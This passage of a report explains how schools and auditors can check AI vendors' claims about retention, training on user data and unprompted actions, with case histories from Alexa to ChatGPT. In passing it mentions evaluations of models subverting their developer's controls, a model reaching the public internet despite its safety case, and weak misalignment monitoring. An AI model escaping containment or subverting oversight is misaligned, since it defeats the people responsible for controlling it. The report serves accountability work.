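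Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against individual malicious insiders, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They considered this unavoidable, because some hardware has to process the unencrypted request and whoever builds that hardware could add a way to copy the request. The same reasoning applies to PCC on Apple's own chips. In 2025 Google published only fingerprints of the server programs and planned to allow outside inspection later, whereas Apple had already committed to publishing the programs themselves.

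Google's Private AI Compute also used to be stateless. In September 2026, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced a persistent memory layer. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the service will store each user's context in an encrypted database, with the keys only on the user's devices. Google published the results of an independent audit along with the plan. Storing this context is still retention, even if Google can't read it. A customer who chose the service because it was stateless will have to ask whether the new memory is on and who can turn it off.

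## What audit access adds

An auditor inside a company can read disks, training records and schedules that outside testers can detect only through their effects. For example, a review commissioned by Meta found that WhatsApp's AI service loaded settings after the hardware had taken its measurement, a flaw users could not have found by sending messages. But the company usually decides what the auditor may see and publish.

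In 2024 most audits of leading models still relied on queries alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) contrasts this black-box access with white-box access to a model's inner workings, such as its weights, and "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documentation and deployment details. Whether the three assurances hold depends mostly on code and deployment details, because every scheduler and nearly every store is outside the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many safety risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

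### Memory: searching the stores

Suppose the maker of the homework assistant gives the school's auditor access to its data stores. The auditor plants canaries through the pupils' web page, as an outside tester would, and then searches for them in every store in the state inventory. The auditor runs the first search while the session is still open, when the canaries must be in the session store. If the search doesn't find them there, either it doesn't work or the maker has shown the auditor the wrong database.

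The auditor searches again after each of the maker's own time limits has passed: one hour for the session, 30 days for the abuse log and 65 days for its backups. Some canaries have to be in messages that the abuse filter will flag, or the test won't cover that log. The maker should trigger a few crashes during test sessions so that the test covers error reports. The auditor can also ask staff to restore a backup that should have expired. If they succeed, the maker has kept it too long.

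A search for the canary's exact text misses copies stored in other forms. A retrieval index may hold only an embedding of the canary, and a memory file may hold a paraphrase. The auditor can compute the canary's embedding and look for a near-identical one, but this would not have found the gradients that Husain and Nguyen's second server saved.

By comparing copies of the system, an auditor can check whether it retains information without guessing how that information is stored. The developer starts three identical copies, A, B and C. The auditor enters essay x into A and B and a different essay x′ of the same length into C, waits an hour, and compares everything the three copies hold. Differences between A and B come from clocks, random numbers and other noise. If C differs from both in a place where A and B agree, the system has retained something about the essay. This directly tests the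 condition s(x) = s(x′). The auditor needs decrypted data, because fresh encryption keys would make all three copies look different. The test also covers only the copies, so the auditor needs separate evidence, such as attestation, that the live servers run the same software.

### Learning: fingerprints and training records

To check that the weights have not changed, the auditor takes fingerprints of the weight files on the serving machines, on dates the host does not know in advance, and compares them with the fingerprint from release day. This method catches the small adapter updates that logprob tracking often misses. If 5% of a large fleet runs a different file, a random sample of 60 machines will include at least one of them with a probability of

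1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If a product adjusts its weights during use, the auditor also has to compare the copy of the weights held in memory. For the homework assistant, the model host would have to grant access to that memory.

Fingerprints also don't show what caused a change. To find the cause, the auditor needs the training data, which white-box access typically leaves out, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The auditor can then list every dataset that went into a new version and trace each one to its source. The auditor can also start from the logs of pupils' questions and list every program and person that has read or copied them.

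Reading a sample of training examples is much less effective. If pupils' text makes up 0.1% of a dataset, 300 random examples have a 26% chance of including any, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. A program can search the whole dataset for canaries. Such a search might find nothing for a product like Cursor's Composer, which learns from users' reactions, but the list of the training job's inputs would include the interactions.

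### Unprompted action: schedulers, permissions and event records

An outsider who watches idle devices for a month will probably miss a message that the maker sends on one day a year. An auditor who reads the scheduler can find the scheduled job on any day once the maker has set it up. The system's permissions show what else it could do, and the history of server settings shows whether the maker briefly turned a feature on.

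Event records show what the system has done. The model host bills the maker for every call to the model, so the auditor can compare the bill with users' requests. Suppose the host billed a million calls in October, but pupils and teachers sent only 940,000 messages. Many of the other 60,000 calls may be harmless, such as retries after a network error or checks for signs of self-harm. But if 4,000 came from a nightly job that is missing from the inventory, the auditor has found a program that starts the model without a request. The auditor then compares the mail server's records with the requests too, because a program can send a message without calling the model.

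### A work plan for the homework assistant

The visits can be short, but the whole plan takes about ten weeks because the backups take so long to expire.

1. **Trace one live request** with an engineer and note every place its text goes. Look for a store or supplier that the inventory lacks.
2. **Plant 60 canaries**: 20 in ordinary sessions, 20 in messages that the abuse filter should flag, and 20 in sessions that end in a crash. Search for them during the session, after an hour, on day 31 and on day 66. Look for canaries that have outlived their limit, and for canaries missing from a store that should hold them.
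3. **Fingerprint the weights** on 60 random machines on each of three unannounced dates. Look for two fingerprints under one version number.
4. **List what every training job has read** since the release. Look for a job that read pupils' text, and for gaps in the records.
5. **Match a month of actions to requests** by program, then check 300 of the matches by hand. Look for actions without a request, and for requests that someone entered after the action.
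6. **Interview the people who fix faults**, who may copy data by hand. Ask how they investigated the last serious one. Look for exports that no log mentions.

If all 300 matches hold up, the rule of three puts the share of false matches below 1%, at 95% confidence.

The auditor should work from the original records because summaries can contain mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

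### What each level of access can settle

The table applies the levels of access to the three assurances. "No memory" here includes no retention.

| Access | No memory | No learning | No unprompted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can refute it, but cannot detect silent storage | Can show that outputs changed, but rarely why | Can refute it, but misses rare triggers |
| Logprobs | Can reveal weaker traces of earlier sessions | Can reveal very small weight updates, but not their cause | Add nothing |
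| Weights | Add little, since most stores are elsewhere | Settle whether the weights changed, but not which data changed them | Add nothing |
| Code, settings, logs and training records | Can settle it for every store in scope | Can settle it, together with the weights | Can settle it for every program in scope |
| Staff interviews | Can point to a missing store | Can point to unrecorded training | Can point to manual or planned triggers |

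Interviews alone are rarely conclusive, because an engineer may be mistaken or may not know about another team's system, so they work best alongside documents. For one review, METR (2025) received internal documents from Anthropic, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Auditors with more access still need to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system. The code an auditor reads in an office may differ from the code that runs when pupils use the system. If the auditor types a canary into the public page and then finds it in the maker's database, this links the public system to the one being inspected.

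### How an audit can mislead

An accurate audit can still leave out the data store that matters. An auditor who examined only the maker's own servers would miss the error-tracking supplier, which keeps pupils' text for 90 days. Choosing stores at random doesn't solve this. If one of a company's 40 stores holds the forbidden records, an auditor who inspects ten at random has a 75% chance of missing it. The auditor should therefore trace where the data goes, and the final report should name every store and supplier that the audit left out.

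An audit can also become outdated, for example if the maker turns on product memory after the auditor leaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes graded levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, calls for continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk. For the homework assistant, this could mean notifying the auditor of every change to the inventory and allowing unannounced visits.

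A dishonest maker could also show the auditor a clean copy of the system. Searching for the canary during an open session is a good defence, because a copy that pupils don't use will not contain the canary. The search does not rule out a second, hidden copy of the data, so the auditor also needs a record of where the live servers send their traffic.

Trusted hardware can link an audit to the system people use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which the developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test data into a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs the results, which go into a public registry, and users can then verify that they are using the model that passed. The method certifies a model's results on safety benchmarks, so the school could use it to confirm which model it is using but not whether the maker deletes anything. The method also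 has the hardware's weaknesses.

Buyers often accept a security certificate in place of an audit. The usual one for software companies is SOC 2, which is, strictly speaking, an accounting firm's report on a company's controls. Every SOC 2 report has to cover security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, usually several months. The company writes the description of the system and may exclude suppliers such as the model host.

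A developer that stored every pupil's essay for ten years in a well-guarded database could get a clean SOC 2 report. The controls may require the developer to keep logs, because logs help to detect intruders. A school that receives a SOC 2 report should check the system description, the period covered, the excluded suppliers and any control on deletion. If the auditor did not test a deletion control, the report gives no evidence of how long the developer keeps data.

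### Terms for assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, developers had the final say over what outside evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quoted contracts that required written approval before publication and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In June 2026, METR (2026) still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

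Anthropic loosened its terms on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has employee-like access, an arrangement the company compares to bank examiners working inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and uses company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

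On 5 November, METR published two reports, based on high-level access, on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, so the terms of access allowed METR to publish a disagreement. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

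Withheld material can change an assessor's view. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls.

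*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo can publish information from interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Under such terms, an auditor who heard from an engineer about an unlisted debugging log would have to find the log or get the company's confirmation before reporting that it exists.

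*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce gets six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models and selected alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

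None of OpenAI's four assessments, as announced, examines what ChatGPT keeps about its users or whether their conversations are used for training. Apollo's work on internal use comes closest to addressing unprompted action, but it covers attempts at subversion, not scheduled messages to customers. A buyer therefore cannot treat the presence of embedded assessors as evidence for any of the three assurances. Future audits could cover these assurances. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around specific claims that the assessor tries to verify or falsify, and a precise statement about retention would fit that format.

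Critics also question the assessors' independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The October terms came a month later. Their lack of a veto answers part of the objection, but METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent. Funding raises the same concern. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

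### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. These are reasonable grounds for redacting a report on research methods, but they apply less to the three assurances. A fingerprint of the weights does not reveal them, and an auditor can report that a canary survived for 90 days without describing how the company trains its models. If the company fears that the auditor might copy the weights or test data, a protocol like the one in *Attestable Audits* can keep both confidential.

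Security is a more serious objection, because every outsider with access gives attackers another target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public models in March, then probed METR's systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it described both incidents as near misses. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and devices, as Transluce will. They can also limit how widely information is shared. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

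Audits also raise privacy concerns, because an auditor who reads the homework assistant's logs would read children's messages. Canaries largely avoid this, since the auditor searches only for text from test accounts. The auditor usually needs only times and identifiers to match actions with requests. If the auditor needs a message's text to settle a doubtful case, the maker can show that one record with the names removed.

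Auditors have their own interest in privacy, because a developer that logs their queries can learn what they are looking for. OpenAI has offered some outside testers zero data retention for this kind of work, so those testers relied on the kind of assurance that an auditor might want to check.

### Powers to demand access under EU law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the homework assistant (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can demand documents and access to a model without the developer's consent, order corrective measures, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

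Access to the model usually follows a request for documents. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks at EU level.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the access to include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The Commission may ask for everything the provider's employees can see, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluation. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

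The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider any contract they had with the provider, or another one, in at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that had recently worked under contract inside Anthropic or OpenAI could expect questions about that contract.

These powers would let an examiner look for prompt caches and weight updates at the model host, but only to check whether the host meets its duties under the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. An examiner could not use them to check a small company's claim that its homework assistant remembers nothing. The Act's rules for high-risk uses in education apply from December 2027. Article 74 will then give national authorities access to the documentation and training data of any assistant that counts as high-risk, and to its source code if other checks are not enough.

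The GDPR already provides stronger tools for checking claims about retention. Article 58 lets data-protection authorities demand personal data and enter premises to inspect equipment. A school can also act without an authority if the maker handles pupils' data on its behalf, because Article 28 then requires their contract to allow audits, including inspections, by the school or an auditor it appoints. The maker has to impose the same data-protection duties on the model host. Large hosts often offer a SOC 2 report instead of an inspection, so the school should settle before signing whether its auditor may search the host's logs for canaries.

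## Assurances that proved wrong, and what exposed them

Regulators and customers rarely use their rights to inspect a developer's servers, and the best-documented failures came out in other ways, mostly through journalists, lawsuits and investigations that took years. Some of the assurances were false when the company gave them. Others failed because of a technical fault or stopped being true when circumstances changed, and a few were accurate but easy to misread. A buyer should treat these cases differently, because a fault calls for better testing, while a company that made a false statement may make another.

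Several of the cases concern a voice assistant, a photo app or a browser. These products are old enough that legal proceedings about them have ended.

### Alexa recordings that parents had deleted

Amazon promised users of its voice assistant Alexa that they could "view, hear, and delete" their voice recordings at any time. Alexa saves each request as both an audio file and a text transcript. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, alleged that Amazon deleted files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products.

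Journalists found the transcripts first. Roll Call's *Why does Alexa save transcripts of user conversations?* (2019) credits an investigation by the technology site CNET, which found that Amazon kept the text on its servers after users had deleted the audio. Senator Chris Coons wrote to Amazon on 23 May 2019 to ask why, and TechCrunch reported that the company's reply confirmed CNET's findings. Privacy advocates complained to the FTC the same year. A federal judge did not approve the settlement until July 2023, according to Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children’s Data*.

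More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, with their names and birth dates. Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, and even then some databases kept the transcripts. The FTC also alleged that Amazon used the data it had unlawfully kept to improve Alexa's algorithm, so the case concerns learning as well as retention.

Separately, Amazon discovered in early 2018 that some location data remained after users pressed delete. It first took corrective action in September 2019 and, after several faulty fixes, had the problem under control in early 2022. Once a company knows of such a fault, continuing to promise deletion is not an honest mistake.

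Amazon paid a $25 million penalty, or at most about $31 for each child's profile. The order bars Amazon from using voice or location data to create or improve any product once a customer has asked for that data to be deleted. Amazon also had to delete inactive child accounts and notify users of the case. It responded publicly by citing its existing protections, including parental consent and controls for deleting both recordings and transcripts. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

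A parent could hardly have detected the problem at home, because Alexa would not normally repeat a deleted sentence. An auditor with access to Amazon's databases could have spoken a distinctive test phrase to the device, deleted the recording in the app and searched for the transcript.

### Everalbum and the order to delete models

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and it turned on face recognition for every user of the mobile app. From July 2018, according to the FTC, the company led users to believe that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on. Its help page told users that by doing so they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use their face data.

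The assurance that the app used face recognition only with users' permission was true in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union, where the app had asked for permission since May 2018. Everywhere else, face recognition was on and users could not turn it off until April 2019. A tester with an account in Texas would have confirmed the assurance, while one in Ohio could have refuted it just by seeing the app group photos by face without permission.

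Users could not see what else Everalbum did with their photos. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to create four datasets. It used these datasets to develop face recognition, including a version it sold to businesses, though it did not give those businesses the photos. It also told some users who asked about closing their accounts that this would "permanently delete all photos and videos". The FTC alleged that, until at least October 2019, Everalbum deleted none of the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts.

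NBC News reported on the business use of the photos in May 2019, and the FTC announced a settlement in January 2021. Everalbum had to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- the face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not given express consent;
- every face-recognition model or algorithm developed with users' photos or videos.

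The third item was unusual. Without it, Everalbum could have deleted every photo and still profited from the models trained on them. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement an "important course correction" from earlier settlements, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

The order let Everalbum keep the embeddings of users who had consented, but required it to delete any model trained on users' photos, even if some of those users had agreed. A practical reason for the difference is that each embedding is a separate record, which a company can delete while keeping the others, whereas removing one person's influence from a trained model usually means retraining it without that person's data.

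It is hard to check that a company has obeyed such an order. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, Everalbum had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC promised to make the report public. But that report is another statement by the company. An examiner would need the training records to identify every model built from the four datasets, including later models that started from an earlier one's weights. The examiner could then search the company's machines for files whose fingerprints match those models, but would miss copies on machines not searched.

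The FTC listed no fine for Everalbum in its announcement, but warned that each later violation could cost up to $43,280. Amazon received a larger penalty but a weaker technical remedy. According to the FTC's summary, the Alexa order bars Amazon from training on data that users have asked it to delete, but the summary does not mention deleting models that Amazon had already trained.

### Siri recordings that nobody requested

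Apple told Congress in 2018 that the iPhone listened only for the phrase "Hey Siri" before it started recording a request. In July 2019 a contractor who had reviewed Siri recordings told The Guardian that they often included private conversations the assistant had captured by mistake. Users sued Apple that year.

The case ended in a $95 million settlement. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that claims were open to US owners of Siri devices whose private communications Apple had obtained "as a result of an unintended Siri activation". The period covered was September 2014 to the end of 2024. Courthouse News reported that Apple did not admit wrongdoing. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* says Apple agreed to permanently delete individual recordings from before October 2019 and to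 explain publicly what it stores from users who opt in to helping improve Siri.

The accidental activations were a fault, but Apple chose to keep the recordings and let contractors listen to them. Discarding accidental recordings would have limited the harm. The settlement did not establish how often Siri recorded by mistake. "Hey Siri" had far fewer accidental triggers than "Alexa" in the laboratory tests of smart speakers, but if each of 100 million devices made even one accidental recording a year, Apple would receive 100 million of them.

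Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated Apple's potential liability at trial at about $1.5 billion. The $95 million settlement was roughly 6% of that. According to court documents, only 3% to 5% of eligible people were expected to claim. Each could receive up to $20 per device for at most five devices. Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* dates the first payments to about 23 January 2026, more than six years after the contractor's account.

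OpenAI disclosed a fault in its controls in September 2026, when it paused training of its most capable models because one had reached the public internet. Its safety case had assumed this could not happen, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

### Deleted chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

OpenAI's policy for ordinary ChatGPT accounts is to permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang in New York ordered the company to stop deleting them, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The publishers argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to obtain paywalled articles, according to CyberInsider. The order covered all "output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

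According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), first published on 5 June, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most customers of the company's API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. A school could therefore still rely on the 30-day deletion period for its Edu accounts, but a pupil who used a free account at home could not.

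OpenAI's promise had an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. In the same document, the company advertises "permanent removal" within 30 days near the top and gives the exception in the detailed policy at the end. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections to the order and suggested that a similar clause in the user agreement already allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings. The full promise was therefore never false, but the exception went from covering an occasional chat to covering nearly all deleted chats on the affected accounts.

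The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an order Wang signed on 9 October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts the two sides had agreed on.

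OpenAI wrote on 22 October that it still held user data from April to September 2025, in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could access. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted in the weeks before the order were still within their 30-day deletion period. An American who deleted a chat on 1 June would have expected it to be gone by 1 July, but OpenAI probably still had it in late October. Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, describes a further dispute that November over 20 million randomly sampled conversations.

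An external deletion test would not have detected any of this, but users could learn of the change from the court's public order or from OpenAI's explanation 23 days later.

The order did not affect customers whose API contracts provided for zero data retention. OpenAI explained that it never stored their prompts and replies, so it had nothing to preserve. If the homework assistant's maker had used OpenAI's API without such a contract, the order would have applied to pupils' questions too, whatever the maker had promised schools. The maker's exception for legal holds could therefore cover every pupil's questions, so the school should ask how much data the maker and the model host store at any time.

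### Delete buttons and private windows

*One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, November 2026) drew attention to OpenAI's help pages on ChatGPT's memory, where the company warns that a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from. The option "Delete and turn off memory" removes the remembered information but leaves past chats in place. If the user later turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete every chat, archived chat, file and memory that contains it, and disconnect any linked app that also has it.

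A saved memory can survive for much longer than the 30 extra days given in Rojas' headline. That period applies to logs of memories that the user has already deleted. Suppose a user mentions a job loss, deletes the chat on 1 March and discovers the saved memory on 1 September. The memory has then outlasted the chat by six months, and if the user deletes it that day, a log of it may remain until 1 October.

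OpenAI published these statements itself, and they were accurate. Some users misread the delete button because they assume there is only one copy of a chat. The remedy is also simpler than in the Alexa case. OpenAI could ask users who delete a chat whether they also want to delete the memories made from it.

The dispute over Incognito mode, a private-browsing option in Google's Chrome browser, is harder to classify. Google told users who opened an Incognito window, "Now you can browse privately". Bloomberg Government's *Google Agrees to Delete Web Browsing Data as it Settles ‘Incognito’ Lawsuit* (2024) summarises the complaint that users filed in 2020, which said that the mode let people turn off data collection in Chrome but that Google advertising tools built into many websites still collected their data. Whether the assurance was false depends on where the system boundary is drawn. A user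 who thought of Google as one company would have included those tools, while Google could answer that the promise concerned the browser.

The two sides reached a settlement in December 2023 and filed its terms on 1 April 2024. Liedtke (2024) reports in *Google will get rid of billions of files as part of settlement* that Google agreed to delete or de-identify billions of records from more than 136 million people in the US. The Record's *Google to delete billions of web browsing data records to resolve lawsuit* adds that Google had to state clearly on Incognito's opening page that it collects data, and for five years let users of the mode block third-party cookies (tracking files set by other companies' sites).

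The plaintiffs had asked for $5 billion and received no damages. The settlement left people free to seek money individually, and Winston & Strawn's *Google Agrees to Scrub Users’ “Incognito” Browsing Data* (2024) notes that lawyers had already filed claims in California for over a thousand users. Google said it had "always believed" the suit was meritless, Fortune (2024) reported, and no court decided in the class action whether the company had misled anyone. The changed wording suggests the old page did not make the boundary clear enough.

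### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme finding

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. The pattern resembled the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

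Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had studied these enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic suggested.

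Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The dispute remains open, and *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre stopped using Claude despite Anthropic's reply.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence that Claude learned from the team's chats. DNA databases contain the same patterns for everyone who searches them, so two independent searches can reach the same result. To determine whether Claude learned from the chats, an examiner would have to distinguish between four explanations: independent discovery, training on the chats, access to the chats during the search, and guidance from people.

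An examiner could easily rule out training by comparing two dates. The Copenhagen team can show when it first described the pattern to Claude, and Anthropic can show when it stopped adding data, including any later fine-tuning data, to the model that ran the search. If Anthropic stopped first, the model cannot have learned the pattern from those chats. The examiner would also need to know which accounts and privacy settings the team used, because Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to allow training on chats with the user's permission.

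If the dates overlap, the examiner should search the training data. Finding a DNA sequence from a public database would prove nothing, since it could have come from another source. A working name the team invented, or a labelling mistake found only in its notes, would be much stronger evidence. Such a detail would work almost like a canary, a random string planted in text so that it can be traced. The examiner should also list every training job that used user transcripts, because a text search could miss a job that used summaries or ratings instead of the original text.

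Access to the chats would have to be checked in other records. The transcript store's log, if complete, would show whether any person or program opened the team's conversations. The agents' own records would show everything that entered their context windows during the 21 hours.

Those records also contain the instructions from Anthropic's scientists. An instruction to look for anything unusual in viral DNA would support the company's account. If a scientist had told the agents to examine repeats near this enzyme, Mestre's suspicion about human guidance would be right, and the examiner would have to ask where the scientist got the idea.

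Anthropic could also repeat the search with a version of Claude trained before the team's first relevant chat. If the older version found the pattern in several of 20 attempts, the chats were not necessary for the discovery, though they could still have influenced the original search. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model may be less capable.

Asking the current Claude about the enzymes would not help, because a newer model's answers could come from the public announcement. Apart from the team's own chats, Anthropic holds nearly all the useful evidence. It could let an independent auditor examine that evidence without publishing the training data or other users' conversations.

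### How failures come to light

Users notice failures that appear on their screens, often within days. They reported the ChatGPT conversations that seemed to start by themselves and the 2025 drop in Claude's quality. Silent retention took much longer to expose, usually through a journalist, an insider or a legal demand for documents. Among the cases here, only the shared prompt caches were found by systematic outside tests.

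| Case | Kind of error | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa transcripts | False statement, as alleged | Journalists, then a regulator |
| Alexa location data | Fault, then false statement, as alleged | A regulator, years after Amazon discovered it |
| Everalbum | False statements, as alleged | Journalists, then a regulator |
| Siri recordings | Fault | A contractor's account in the press, then litigation |
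| OpenAI's research model | Fault | The company's own disclosure |
| OpenAI's deleted chats | Changed circumstances | Litigation |
| ChatGPT memories | Users' misreading | The company's own disclosure |
| Incognito mode | Disputed | Litigation |
| Shared prompt caches | Sharing that some providers had not disclosed | Researchers |
| ChatGPT writing first | Fault | User reports |
| Claude's drop in quality | Faults | User reports |
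| Anthropic's enzyme finding | Open | A user's report |

These cases are a biased sample of all failures, because nobody can list the undetected ones. Suppose 200 assurances fail, 100 in ways that users can see and 100 silently. If 50% of the visible failures and 2% of the silent ones become known, the public record will contain 50 visible failures and two silent ones. Anyone who relied on that record would conclude that about 4% of failures are silent, when the true share is 50%.

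Delay adds to the bias. Four years passed between CNET's report on Alexa and the court's approval of the settlement, so failures in chat assistants launched since 2024 may not reach a court until 2028 or later. The settled cases on learning concern a photo app and a voice assistant, but they don't show that newer products keep their promises better. Journalists and class-action lawyers also have more reason to investigate Amazon or Apple than the small maker of a homework assistant.

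Some allegations in the table may also be exaggerated or wrong, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. In the Alexa, Everalbum, Siri and Incognito cases, the parties settled before any court had ruled on whether the company broke its promise.

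## Reaching a verdict and keeping it current

After the tests and the auditor's visits, the school has canary results, traffic recordings, fingerprints and interview notes, and must decide how far to believe the maker of the homework assistant. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power organise such material in an assurance case, a written argument that the evidence supports a claim. They call it a safety case if the claim is about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, such as a test result; and an argument, which is the reasoning that links the two.

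Few AI systems have a case that meets this standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation. The school has an easier task, because its claims are much narrower than "this system is safe".

An assurance case also lists its defeaters, the reasons why a claim could be false even though the evidence is genuine. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that outsiders help look for them, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The school could ask a parent who writes software to spend a day working out how each claim about the assistant might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, check the logic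 first, then search for defeaters, and only then assign probabilities.

### The case for each claim

The table assumes that the school has run the outside tests and the auditor has finished the ten-week plan. All the results are invented. "Remembers nothing" and "never learns from pupils" each contain two promises, so each takes two rows.

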